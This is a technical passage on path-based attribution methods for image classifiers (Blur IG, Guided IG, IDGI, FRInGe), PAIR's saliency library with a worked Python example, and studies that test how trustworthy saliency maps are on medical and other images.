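Attribution assumes that moving towards the baseline only removes information. If the path adds something, the addition may change the score. Random noise creates new peaks and pits, and Xu and colleagues blame a noise baseline for spurious highlights in IG's map of a starfish. A black baseline creates no new peaks or pits, but it can deepen existing pits.

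The guarantee doesn't rule out all new features. If a thin ridge joins a low hill to a higher one, blur can lower the ridge faster than the hills and create a second peak where there was only a slope. A network can also recognize new things in a blurred picture. As blurred images were sharpened until the network labeled them "lemon", the most common earlier label was "ping-pong ball".

Xu and colleagues tested how natural Blur IG's path was, using 50 correctly classified images from each of 100 classes. For each image, they took the last wrong label the network predicted along the path before the correct one and measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. Their test for a difference of more than 0.25 only just reached significance (t = 1.674, against a threshold of 1.660),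 so the result is modest evidence that Blur IG's path is more natural.

More usefully, Blur IG shows the scale of the features a network uses. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution accumulated while the blur's standard deviation σ fell from 6 to 3 pixels, and for "Maltese dog", while it fell from 3 to 0. The two objects fill their pictures to a similar extent, so size alone does not explain the difference. A network can recognize an arch from its coarse shape, but probably needs the texture of the fur to tell one breed from another. A single saliency map does not show this difference in scale, and Xu and colleagues recommend viewing a series of maps at different scales.

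One of their examples can also be checked without relying on the map. The network correctly classified a carton as "eggnog", and only Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the carton. The network classified similar containers without the printed label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's map, though only for one product.

Blur IG still uses a reference, the fully blurred image, and the user has to decide how much blur is enough, although Xu and colleagues present the method as free of the baseline problem. It is also biased towards shape. The Laplacian is zero in a flat area, so a pixel in the middle of a large uniform patch gets no attribution until the blur is wide enough to reach the patch's edges.

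The Blur IG paper compared methods numerically by checking their scores against human annotations. It used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random pixel inside the annotated area scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On 9,684 ImageNet pictures with boxes around the objects, Blur IG scored 0.738, black-baseline IG scored 0.710, and XRAI scored the highest at 0.836.

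The order changed on 141 retinal photographs, where the network was used to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Blur IG scored 0.831, IG 0.828 and XRAI 0.805. XRAI's segments suit whole animals better than tiny spots on a retina. Blur IG's 0.003 lead over IG means little on such a small sample. On F1, another measure of overlap with the annotations, IG was ahead, 0.307 to 0.293.

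### Guided IG

The Blur IG path depends on the image but not on the network. *Guided Integrated Gradients* uses a path that depends on both, and aims to reduce the speckle that IG leaves on irrelevant parts of a picture. Three of its authors also worked on the XRAI paper, and one worked on the Blur IG paper.

In one of the paper's examples, the score almost stopped changing 30% of the way along the straight line, but the gradient stayed large for the remaining 70%. Over that 70%, the attributions of all the pixels add up to almost nothing, but individual pixels can still have large attributions because positive and negative values cancel in the total. Each pixel's errors often don't average out along the line, because the gradients at different steps are similar and keep adding to the attributions of the same irrelevant pixels.

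An ideal route would keep the total absolute attribution as small as possible, but finding it would require the gradient at every possible image. Guided IG settles for a step-by-step approximation:

1. Compute the gradient at the current picture, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, choose the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and credit each with its movement times its gradient.
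4. Repeat until the picture is complete.

Each step covers an equal share of the total distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in pixel values. If the chosen pixels can't move far enough to cover that share, the algorithm picks the next group using the same gradient.

In the function $x_1 + x_1x_2$, the gradients at (0,0) are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first. Its gradient stays at 0 as long as $x_1$ is 0, so it reaches its final value with an attribution of 0. Then $x_1$ moves with a gradient of 2, and the attributions are (2, 0). This result is awkward because the output would be 1 instead of 2 without $x_2$. Moving pixels while they seem not to matter suppresses noise, but it can also suppress a real contribution that depends on another pixel.

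The rule also makes Guided IG slower than IG. IG's intermediate pictures are known in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. In Guided IG, each picture depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the steps for a single image must run in sequence, though users can still process several images in parallel.

Without limits, the route can stray far from the straight line and pass through pictures unlike anything in the training data. The paper therefore adds anchors, evenly spaced points on the straight line that the route must pass through. With 20 anchors, Guided IG runs separately on 21 segments. Adding more anchors makes the result more like IG's, including its noise.

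### What a route that depends on the model gives up

Guided IG satisfies completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and symmetry, and gives no credit to inputs that don't affect the function's output. The paper leaves additivity, the simplest case of linearity, for further study, but the same small function shows that Guided IG is not additive. The function is the sum of $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = x_1x_2$. Guided IG gives (1, 0) for $f_1$. For $f_2$, the two inputs have equal gradients all along the path, so they move together and get (0.5, 0.5). These attributions add up to (1.5, 0.5), but Guided IG gives (2, 0) for the whole function.

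IG passes this test because it uses the same intermediate images for every function, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Guided IG takes a different path for each function, so its map for the average of several networks may not equal the average of their maps. Similarly, its map for the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores may not equal the "cat" map minus the "dog" map.

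### Scores and what they measure

*Guided Integrated Gradients* reports these AUCs against human annotations, with a black baseline wherever a method needs one:

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
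| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

Guided IG clearly outperforms IG on ImageNet, although Grad-CAM outperforms both. On the 165 retinal photographs, Guided IG without anchors does worse than an edge detector, but with 20 anchors it has the best score in the table. The result also depends on the baseline. When the researchers averaged over two random baselines, IG scored 0.791 and Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.792. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline.

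The Open Images column shows a more basic problem. On these everyday photographs, an edge detector that doesn't use the network agrees with the annotators better than IG does, and Grad-CAM does worse than guessing.

The Softmax Information Curve, which measures how quickly the network's confidence returns as the highlighted pixels are sharpened, reverses that result. On Open Images, IG scored 0.694 and the edge detector 0.537. IG was better at finding pixels that the network could use, although the edge detector was better at finding the objects. Guided IG without anchors scored higher than IG on the annotations but lower on this curve, at 0.634. With 40 anchors, it scored 0.734, higher than IG.

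Annotations can show whether a map is good at locating objects, but not whether the network used those objects, as IG's inventors had pointed out. The retinal annotations are somewhat more informative, because doctors diagnose the disease from visible damage and an accurate network probably uses that damage too. Even so, a low score could mean either that the map is bad or that the network uses an unexpected shortcut.

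The paper also includes a test that needs no annotations, which measures attributions along a loop from an image through two random points and back. Averaged over all loops, each pixel's attribution must be zero, since every loop has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 random loops on Inception, Guided IG's mean squared error was $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$, about a quarter of IG's $5.9 \times 10^{-7}$. This is decent evidence that Guided IG picks up less noise. But a method that gave every pixel zero would get a perfect score, so the test cannot show that the remaining attributions are right.

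### Later path methods

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, kept the existing routes and changed the credit at each step. They split every step into a movement along the gradient and a movement that leaves the output unchanged, and treated the second part as noise. If $g$ is the gradient at step $j$, pixel $i$ receives

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_k g_k^2}\,\big(F(x_{j+1}) - F(x_j)\big)$$

The formula works with IG, Blur IG or Guided IG. Yang and colleagues tested it on 11 ImageNet classifiers and reported that it significantly improved the maps from all three methods. Like Guided IG, it does not satisfy linearity.

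Because IDGI squares the gradients, it also gives every pixel's credit the same sign within a step, a drawback that the paper's axioms do not cover. For $F = x_1 - 0.5x_2$, with both inputs rising from 0 to 1, IG gives credits of 1 and −0.5. IDGI gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the input that lowers the output gets positive credit. An IDGI map may look cleaner partly because it has lost the evidence against the class.

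*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaced the baseline image with a baseline prediction in which every class is equally likely. The method starts from the photograph and changes its pixels so that the network's class probabilities move towards the baseline prediction along the shortest route between the two distributions. It then adds up the gradients along the way. A variant that needs less computation treats all classes other than the target as one.

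Defining "no information" by the prediction alone is risky because tiny, deliberate changes to an image can alter the prediction, as IG's inventors had warned. FRInGe penalizes fine-grained changes to the image, which should reduce this risk. Across six ImageNet networks, Martino and Tschiatschek report the clearest gain on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which considers both the size and order of attributions. They call FRInGe competitive on other measures, so the results don't show a general improvement over earlier path methods such as Guided IG.

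### One interface for any framework

PAIR also rebuilt the library while these methods were appearing. The older package, described on PyPI in PAIR's *Saliency methods for TensorFlow*, worked only with TensorFlow. Users had to supply a TensorFlow graph and session, which held and ran the network in TensorFlow 1. The package included XRAI but not Blur IG or Guided IG.

The version that works with any framework most likely arrived in March 2021. According to piwheels, version 0.0.6 came out on 10 March and version 0.1.1 on 16 March. The release list does not describe the changes, but the jump in numbering fits a redesign. Version 0.2.0 followed on 14 June 2022.

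PAIR split the new package into `tf1`, which keeps the old interface for TensorFlow 1 models, and `core`, which works with any framework that can compute gradients. In `core`, the user writes a `call_model_function` that takes a batch of images and returns the values a method needs, so the library never accesses the network directly. For most methods, these values are the gradients of the chosen score with respect to the pixels, but Grad-CAM needs the last convolutional layer's values and gradients.

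`GetMask` then computes a map for one image, and `GetSmoothedMask` does the same with SmoothGrad. The short example on PAIR's project page leaves out essential parts. It never passes the images through a model, and it uses variables that it has not defined. The following version explains a prediction by MobileNetV2, a classifier that comes with TensorFlow 2:

```python
import numpy as np
import tensorflow as tf
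import saliency.core as saliency

model = tf.keras.applications.MobileNetV2(
    weights="imagenet", classifier_activation=None)

def call_model_function(x_value_batched, call_model_args=None,
                        expected_keys=None):
    images = tf.cast(x_value_batched, tf.float32)
    with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
        tape.watch(images)
        scores = model(images, training=False)
        target = scores[:, call_model_args["class_idx"]]
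    grads = tape.gradient(target, images).numpy()
    return {saliency.base.INPUT_OUTPUT_GRADIENTS: grads}

photo = tf.keras.utils.load_img("gazelle.jpg", target_size=(224, 224))
image = np.array(photo, dtype=np.float32) / 127.5 - 1.0
baseline = np.full_like(image, -1.0)  # black on this model's scale

def score(x, class_idx):
    return float(model(x[None], training=False)[0, class_idx])

class_idx = int(np.argmax(model(image[None], training=False)[0]))
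args = {"class_idx": class_idx}

ig = saliency.IntegratedGradients()
mask = ig.GetMask(image, call_model_function, args,
                  x_baseline=baseline, x_steps=100, batch_size=20)
picture = saliency.VisualizeImageDiverging(mask, percentile=99)

print(mask.sum(), score(image, class_idx) - score(baseline, class_idx))
```

The last line checks completeness. If the two numbers are far apart, the user should raise `x_steps`. The explicit baseline matters because MobileNetV2 expects pixel values from −1 to 1, so an array of zeros would be mid-grey instead of black.

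The library passes `call_model_args` to the user's function without interpreting it, so that function has to select the class. In February 2023 a user reported on PAIR's issue tracker that changing this argument in the PyTorch example notebook did not produce XRAI maps for other classes. PyTorch users also have to rearrange their arrays, because PyTorch models usually expect the colour channels first. The outside package histox, which uses the library with both frameworks, rearranges them inside its version of the function.

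In the library, Guided IG has a `max_dist` setting instead of anchors. At 0 the path is IG's straight line, and at 1 there is no limit on how far it can deviate from that line. The default in histox is 1, which corresponds to the version that scored below an edge detector on retinal photographs.

Both visualization functions combine the three colour channels into one value per pixel and cap extreme values at a chosen percentile. `VisualizeImageGrayscale` sums the channels' absolute values and scales the result to between 0 and 1. `VisualizeImageDiverging` keeps the signs and scales the result to between −1 and 1. Because the functions scale each map separately, equal brightness in two maps does not mean equal attribution.

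`GetSmoothedMask` needs more care, because its default, `magnitude=True`, is the squared version that Hooker and colleagues tested. If $M_k$ is the map of noisy copy $k$, the two formulas are

$$\text{published: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_k \qquad\qquad \text{default: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_k^2$$

A pixel whose attribution is 0.2 in half the copies and −0.2 in the other half gets 0 from the published formula and 0.04 from the default. Squaring removes the signs before either visualization function receives the attributions, so a diverging display shows no negative values. It also breaks the completeness check, because squared IG attributions no longer add up to a difference in output. PAIR's example combines IG with SmoothGrad and keeps the default. Users who want the published formula have to pass `magnitude=False`.

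## Use of the library and later evidence, 2022 to 2026

PAIR has released little since it rebuilt the package. Piwheels lists only one version after June 2022, 0.2.1 of 20 March 2024, which was still the current version on PAIR's PyPI page in November 2025. The source download has grown from 6.2 to 54.2 kilobytes since 2017, and PAIR's GitHub page lists 13 contributors. The slow pace does little harm in itself because the formulas for IG and XRAI do not go out of date, but changes in TensorFlow or NumPy can still break old code.

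PyTorch users can also use Meta's Captum library. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou et al., 2026) used Captum, with another group's extensions for 3D scans, to run 13 methods. PAIR's library includes five of them (plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion, Grad-CAM and IG) but lacks others, such as DeepLIFT and LIME. The 13 did not include XRAI, Blur IG or Guided IG, which are the main reason to choose PAIR's package.

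### Use in research

In *A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods*, Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025) tested all three on 770 radio astronomy images of FRI galaxies, which are brightest near the centre, and FRII galaxies, which have bright outer lobes. For their most accurate classifier, a network called Xception, they compared maps from IG, SmoothGrad, XRAI, Blur IG, Guided IG, Grad-CAM and two relatives of Grad-CAM, among others.

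They judged the maps by eye, showing three galaxies of each type. They rated Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ best because these methods highlighted the centres of FRI galaxies and the outer regions of FRII galaxies. Most of the other maps highlighted background noise or spread over whole columns of pixels.

This is the kind of evidence the SmoothGrad paper offered in 2017, and it has the same weakness. The preferred maps highlight the brightest parts of the picture, as an unprocessed copy of the picture would. Atemkeng and colleagues recommend that future work add quantitative measures. Atemkeng had already used such measures in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2024), which applied Google's Performance Information Curves to brain-tumour scans and chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

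Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in the chest X-rays of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024) describes how they made Grad-CAM and XRAI heatmaps for a small selection of X-rays that the network had flagged, some correctly and some incorrectly. They called this step primarily exploratory because they had no outlines of the abnormalities to compare with the heatmaps.

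### Tests on medical images

When doctors have outlined an abnormality, researchers can score a saliency map against the outline. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods, including IG, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and XRAI, in four ways. A map had to locate the abnormality and change when the researchers randomized the network's weights. It also had to stay similar when they retrained the same kind of network (repeatability) or used a different architecture (reproducibility).

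The preprint *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) reports that all eight methods failed at least one test. Five failed the randomization test on one dataset but only two failed it on the other, so the result depends on the images and the network as well as the method. All eight also located abnormalities less well than networks built for that purpose. The comparison is uneven because those networks were trained on outlines of the abnormalities, but it still supports training a network to locate abnormalities when their location matters.

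The repeatability and reproducibility tests are harder to interpret, because two networks with the same accuracy may use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied a similar set of four criteria to X-rays of arms and hands and concluded that the maps were not trustworthy explanations.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, IG and occlusion, with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others outlined them independently, which showed how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the first set of outlines was 26.6% lower on average than the second group's, and its highest-scoring pixel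 landed inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

Results varied widely around the averages. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the curve of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's top pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the map was at fault. Grad-CAM is probably part of the problem, because its grid is too coarse to trace a thin tube.

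In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in a way that lowered a commercial prototype's area under the curve by 8.6% while its saliency map stayed the same. This result does not depend on human-drawn outlines. Experts identified the altered images correctly less than 44.8% of the time, so a radiologist could see nothing unusual in the X-ray or the saliency map even though the prediction had become worse.

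Three-dimensional scans are harder still. A radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps for *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none highlighted the core of the lesion. The paper promoted a rival method and used Grad-CAM for comparison, but bias in the choice of examples is unlikely to explain a result of zero out of 150.

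IG did better in a study by Ma and colleagues. They trained a network on scans from 488 patients to predict whether head and neck cancer would return, and made maps for another 163 patients. They ranked the 13 methods on each of 24 metrics. The table gives the average ranks of the five methods that are also in PAIR's library, where 1 is best and 7 is the midpoint.

| Method | Faithfulness to the network | Robustness to small changes | Conciseness | Agreement with the anatomy |
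|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IG | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Occlusion | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Plain gradient | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

IG has the best average rank of all 13 methods for agreement with the anatomy and the worst for robustness. Its lead over Guided Backpropagation in faithfulness is not meaningful, because IG's rank varied across metrics with a standard deviation of 4.1. Guided Backpropagation ranks as more faithful than the plain gradient, even though it failed the 2018 randomization tests and the plain gradient passed them.

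IG's excellent anatomical score probably reflects the tumour's brightness in the input rather than insight into the network. Ma and colleagues fed the network the average of the CT scan, the PET scan and a mask marking the tumour, which made the tumour brighter. IG multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so with a black baseline it favours bright areas. The three methods with the best anatomical ranks, IG, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, all multiply in this way.

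Doctors may not need saliency maps to accept an AI tool. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a panel of 37 experts that considered performance and generalizability essential for AI biomarkers but explainability only recommended. Innani and colleagues think explanations matter more than that in high-stakes decisions, but warn that gradient signals are correlational and vary with the scanner, stain and hospital.

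### What an attribution leaves open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can tell from an attribution how the network's output would change if a feature changed a little. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, or a developer might want to know whether the output responds to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. They proved that for any method that is both complete and linear, such as IG, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. Been Kim, one of the paper's four authors, also co-authored SmoothGrad.

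The reason is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness fixes the attribution at $f(x) - f(x')$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the feature gets an attribution of 1 both for $f(x) = x$ and for a function that starts at 0, rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Raising the feature further increases the first output but lowers the second. Linearity extends the problem to many features, because in a sum of one-feature functions each feature must get the attribution it would get alone.

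The toy network that motivated IG shows the opposite mismatch, since its input gets full credit at a point where small changes to it don't affect the output. IG's inventors considered this a strength. They and their critics are both right, because they are addressing different questions. IG accounts for the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline, and people misread it when they use it to predict the effect of a small change.

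The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of small changes that the user cares about, and the family of possible networks must be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. For any reading rule, it then says that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Random guessing gives a sum of 1 for the two rates. Both rates are worst cases over every network in the family, but ordinary training may never produce the networks on which the rule does worst.

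Bilodeau and colleagues tried to show that the problem also arises on average, using the curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. That holds only for some of the baselines that meet the paper's conditions. With n = 2, a baseline of −0.8 gives the wrong sign about 31% of the time, but a baseline of 0.8 does so only about 2% of the time, because an attribution measured from a nearby baseline behaves much more like a slope.

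Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. IG performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. However, the image tests changed single pixels, and people read saliency maps by region, so testing I-shaped strokes or whole patches might have given a different result.

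Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then put it to the network directly, by changing the feature and running the network again. Suppose the output can never change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. If a feature can move by up to $\delta$ and the user wants to catch any effect of at least $\varepsilon$, then $n$ random trials catch it with a probability of at least

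$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% effect on the output, five trials are enough for a 92% detection rate. The number of trials needed rises sharply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary separately, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. A user who only wants to know whether the watermark's presence matters can avoid most of these runs by covering it as a single patch, as occlusion does.

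### Cues that nobody suspects

Covering a watermark to test whether a model relies on it requires someone to suspect the watermark first. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training images to see whether explanations would expose them. Each cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and always appeared with one class. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For normal networks, the rate was under 10%.

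The table gives results for the hospital tag in a task that estimates age from hand X-rays. The numbers are structural similarity scores. Adebayo and colleagues regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reliant network on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
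| Normal network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant against normal network, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also highlight it, somewhat less, when the network does not, so a bright tag is weak evidence of a fault. The maps help even less if the user has only untagged images. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same maps for both networks. The other three methods give different maps, but a user normally has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

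Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among those who had not been warned about possible false cues, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the network. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad median. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV, a method that tests a network's dependence on concepts the user names, rejected the faulty network, with a median rating of 2.

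*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It scores explanations by how well they separate networks that rely on a cue from normal ones. The two papers are compatible because a map can contain a detectable difference that a person looking at it would not notice.

### How the choice of score changes the result

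The values in a saliency map are continuous, so measuring its overlap with an outline requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used PAIR's library to test how much that threshold matters. The study used a network that classified skin lesions as melanoma or not, and compared seven kinds of map with outlines of the lesions in 500 images. The LIME maps came from a separate package. The last column combines the scores at 19 thresholds.

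| Method | Overlap at 0.3 | Overlap at 0.5 | Overlap at 0.7 | Area over all thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

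LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, so a researcher could change which method ranks first by choosing a different threshold. The combined score is an improvement, but it still depends on how a method scales its values. For example, taking the square root of every value in a map would change the area without changing the order of the pixels.

The settings also put two methods at a disadvantage. Aksoy standardized the images and gave IG a baseline of zero, which after standardization means ImageNet's average colour instead of black. Guided IG ran with no limit on its path, a setting that had already produced poor results on Google's retinal photographs. XRAI's lead in finding lesions is large enough to hold despite these settings. XRAI's score rose from 0.106 on small lesions to 0.254 on large ones, while Blur IG's stayed at 0.096.

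In most comparisons in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), the deeper network's maps matched the annotated outlines no better than the shallower one's. The study compared 11 networks, with 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters, on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet images, using five methods that included plain gradients, IG and Grad-CAM. Some networks predicted well even though their maps barely overlapped the annotated area, which could again mean either that the network relied on a shortcut or that the map was bad.

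In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem: most evaluation scores are designed for the question "why husky?" when the user may be asking "why husky and not Shih-tzu?" A map of fur texture could be a good answer to the second question but useless for explaining why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. They propose four new measures that take the question into account. PAIR's library can already produce maps for the second kind of question if the user's function returns the gradients of the husky score minus the Shih-tzu score.
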